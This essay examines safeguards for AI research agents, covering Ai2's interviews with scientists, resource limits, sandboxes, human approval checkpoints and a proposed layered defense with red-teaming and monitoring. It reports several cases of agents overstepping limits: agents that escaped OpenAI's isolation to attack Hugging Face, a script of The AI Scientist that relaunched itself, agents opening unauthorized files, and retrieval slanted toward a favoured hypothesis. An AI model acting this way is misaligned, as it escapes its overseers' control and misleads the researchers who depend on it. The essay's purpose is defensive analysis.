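Ai2 interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many welcomed help with time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. But they also wanted scientists to help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents work and how to evaluate them.

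Ai2 grouped the interviewees' concerns into five parts of scientific trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct answer satisfies only some of these. For example, if an agent reads confidential files without the researcher's authorization, its result may be unsuitable for scientific use even if every number is right.

A storage quota wouldn't prevent this, because reading a file takes up no space. A sandbox would, if the files are outside it, but a researcher may have to give the agent some records from a folder that also contains others. Ai2 suggests testing whether coding agents open files outside their authorized scope, as well as whether their code works.

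Several interviewees check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favored hypothesis. Selective retrieval is harder to catch at a human checkpoint because the reviewer sees only the studies the agent found.

The interviewees also considered how using AI affected their own skills. An early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from the work. These skills also matter for safety, because a scientist who has never done an analysis by hand will have more trouble noticing when an agent does it badly.

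Seventeen interviews can show what concerns scientists have, but not how common each concern is. Ai2 recruited the interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so they may have thought about AI more than their colleagues. Ai2 has only proposed its tests so far, and plans to develop them with scientists.

### A dangerous experiment can stay within every limit

Limits on time and storage control how much of these resources a program uses, but not what it uses them for. In 2024, Lu and colleagues illustrated this weakness by imagining The AI Scientist connected to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out biology experiments that customers order online. If someone encouraged the system to look for new and interesting biological materials, it could create a dangerous virus or poison without its overseer intending it, and harm people "before we can intervene". Sakana AI included the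 same warning in its launch post.

None of the safeguards for the 2024 behaviors would stop such an order. It might be a text file of a few kilobytes that leaves the computer in under a second, and it needs no extra processes or unusual libraries. Blocking the internet wouldn't help either, because the operator has to allow a connection to the laboratory for the system to work.

Lu and colleagues make a similar point about software. A system asked to create new and interesting programs could produce dangerous malware. A sandbox can contain the malware during testing, but people usually create software to use it outside the sandbox.

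Computers can also enforce limits that guard against some physical dangers. Ai2 mentions temperature limits and toxic materials as constraints that an agent should respect when it automates a laboratory procedure. A cloud laboratory could refuse any order that exceeds a certain temperature or includes a listed toxin. But a list can't include a poison nobody has made before, and the system in the example is looking for something new. Someone has to judge the likely product before the robots make it, as people did in the Virtual Lab when they decided which nanobodies to produce.

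Limits also fail when agents get around them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents found a way to communicate and reach an outside company. GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, concluded from sandbox breakouts that an AI in a laboratory needs firm guidelines on what it can do, where it can get information and how much autonomy it has. It describes a division of work in which the AI runs experiments while scientists set the objectives and constraints, interpret the results and manage the risks.

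The Hugging Face attack weakens the engineering position but doesn't refute it. A gap in a sandbox is a reason to fix the gap and to test with agents that are good at finding gaps. But developers can no longer assume that a limit is out of an agent's reach just because it is in a different file or on a different machine.

### People may approve what they haven't read

A human checkpoint offers little protection if the reviewer clicks "approve" without looking, which is likely when there is so much to review. In the system that Wehr and colleagues describe, the agents wrote an average of 7,696 lines of code per study. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need more than 38 hours to check one study's code. The system took about 17 hours to produce the entire study, excluding data collection.

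The problem grows with the number of experiments. CodeScientist wrote an average of 506 lines of code per attempt, so reading all 250 attempts at the same speed would take more than 630 hours. Jansen and colleagues instead had a language model flag interesting results for people to examine. This made the work feasible, but people might not have seen results the model overlooked.

Responsibility also becomes unclear when people approve work they don't have time to check properly. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarizes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no person is clearly responsible when an agent's error causes harm. Research institutions may need new roles, such as specialists in validating AI work. They would have the time and training that a busy laboratory head may lack, but they would have to review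 the same volume of code.

The best reply is to ask people for fewer and narrower decisions. Nobody needed to read thousands of lines of code to check the age range in the psychology study. In the workshop test, the decision to withdraw the papers didn't depend on anyone paying attention at the end. Developers could also reduce the reading by having the harness compare each version of a script with the previous one and show a person only the changes that affect time limits, imported libraries, network connections or files outside the working folder. A timeout edit would then appear as one highlighted line.

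Developers could test whether the approver catches bad requests by occasionally inserting one that should be rejected, such as a study with the wrong age range. If the approver accepts most of these, the checkpoint provides little protection.

### Tight limits can make research worse

Lu and colleagues valued some of the surprises that loose controls allowed. Besides repairing the missing folder, The AI Scientist produced plots and results that differed greatly from anything in the templates. For one paper on diffusion models, it made large changes to the code it had received in order to plot how the balance between two parts of the network shifted over time.

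Like the folder repair, these results are a reason to let the agent edit its code freely, but not to give it unlimited processes and storage.

Resource limits also have drawbacks. Half of CodeScientist's 250 attempts ended at a limit, 80 after using up their 25 debugging rounds and 45 after reaching six hours. Some of these might have succeeded with more time, while others would only have cost more before failing. Jansen and colleagues also kept the experiments small to save money. They acknowledge that small samples produce false positives and can hide all but the largest effects. The small samples therefore probably contributed to the findings that disappeared when the developer repeated the experiments with more data.

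The psychology project had a similar problem. The system calculated that its third study needed 566 participants, but it analyzed the dataset from the first study, which had complete data from only 277. Reusing that dataset limited costs and the number of people involved, but it left the study with about half the sample the system had calculated it needed.

The adjustable timeout could reduce these drawbacks. An agent could use more time or storage up to a fixed ceiling, but would have to ask a person before exceeding it. The request should state what the extra resources are for and what the agent has already tried. People would then decide on only a few unusual experiments, and routine ones could continue without interruption.

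### Layered defenses

Each safeguard misses something that another might catch, so some researchers propose combining several. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) outlines three layers of safeguards for scientific agents.

The first is a red-teaming layer, in which agents with expertise in a scientific field invent realistic attacks and record the ones that succeed. Developers use those attacks to train and test the second layer, a language model that acts as the system's trusted reasoning engine and monitors the agents for unsafe behavior. The third layer screens the system's inputs and outputs. For example, a request to summarize a drug's side effects would be low risk, while a request for new chemical structures that ignores toxicity filters would be high risk, and the system could block it. Further checks would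 screen the output for unsafe laboratory instructions, false claims and private data.

Chaturvedi and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory present this as a concept. They are building prototypes and plan to measure how well the layers work and how much computing they require. They also found almost no tests of whether someone could use a scientific agent to exhaust a shared computer's resources. The runaway processes and full disk of 2024 were accidents, but an attacker could try to cause the same problems deliberately.

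Their three layers mostly examine text and don't include process caps or storage quotas. They might miss the single line that made The AI Scientist's script relaunch itself, which a process cap would have contained whatever the line looked like. Screening and resource limits therefore complement each other:

| Problem | Resource limits | Screening by a model | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
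| A script that multiplies | Contain it | Might notice the line in advance | Usually too slow |
| A paper that misdescribes its experiment | No effect | Can catch some cases with access to the code | Can catch more, but takes hours of expert work |
| An agent that reads unauthorized files | A sandbox prevents it if the files are outside | Can flag it in the logs | Can limit which files the agent receives |
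| A dangerous order to a cloud laboratory | Little effect | Might recognize the danger | Can stop the order before the robots begin |

A process cap, a model that reads the code and a biologist who reviews the order are very different safeguards, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason than the two checkers in SafeScientist, which often missed the same requests.

Layers of safeguards also slow the work down. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest studying "adaptive scrutiny", in which the system checks requests more thoroughly when they seem more dangerous. This would save time on ordinary projects, but a dangerous project that seemed routine at the start would receive the least attention. The system should therefore reassess the risk whenever a project changes direction, when an agent asks for a new tool, and before anything goes to a laboratory.
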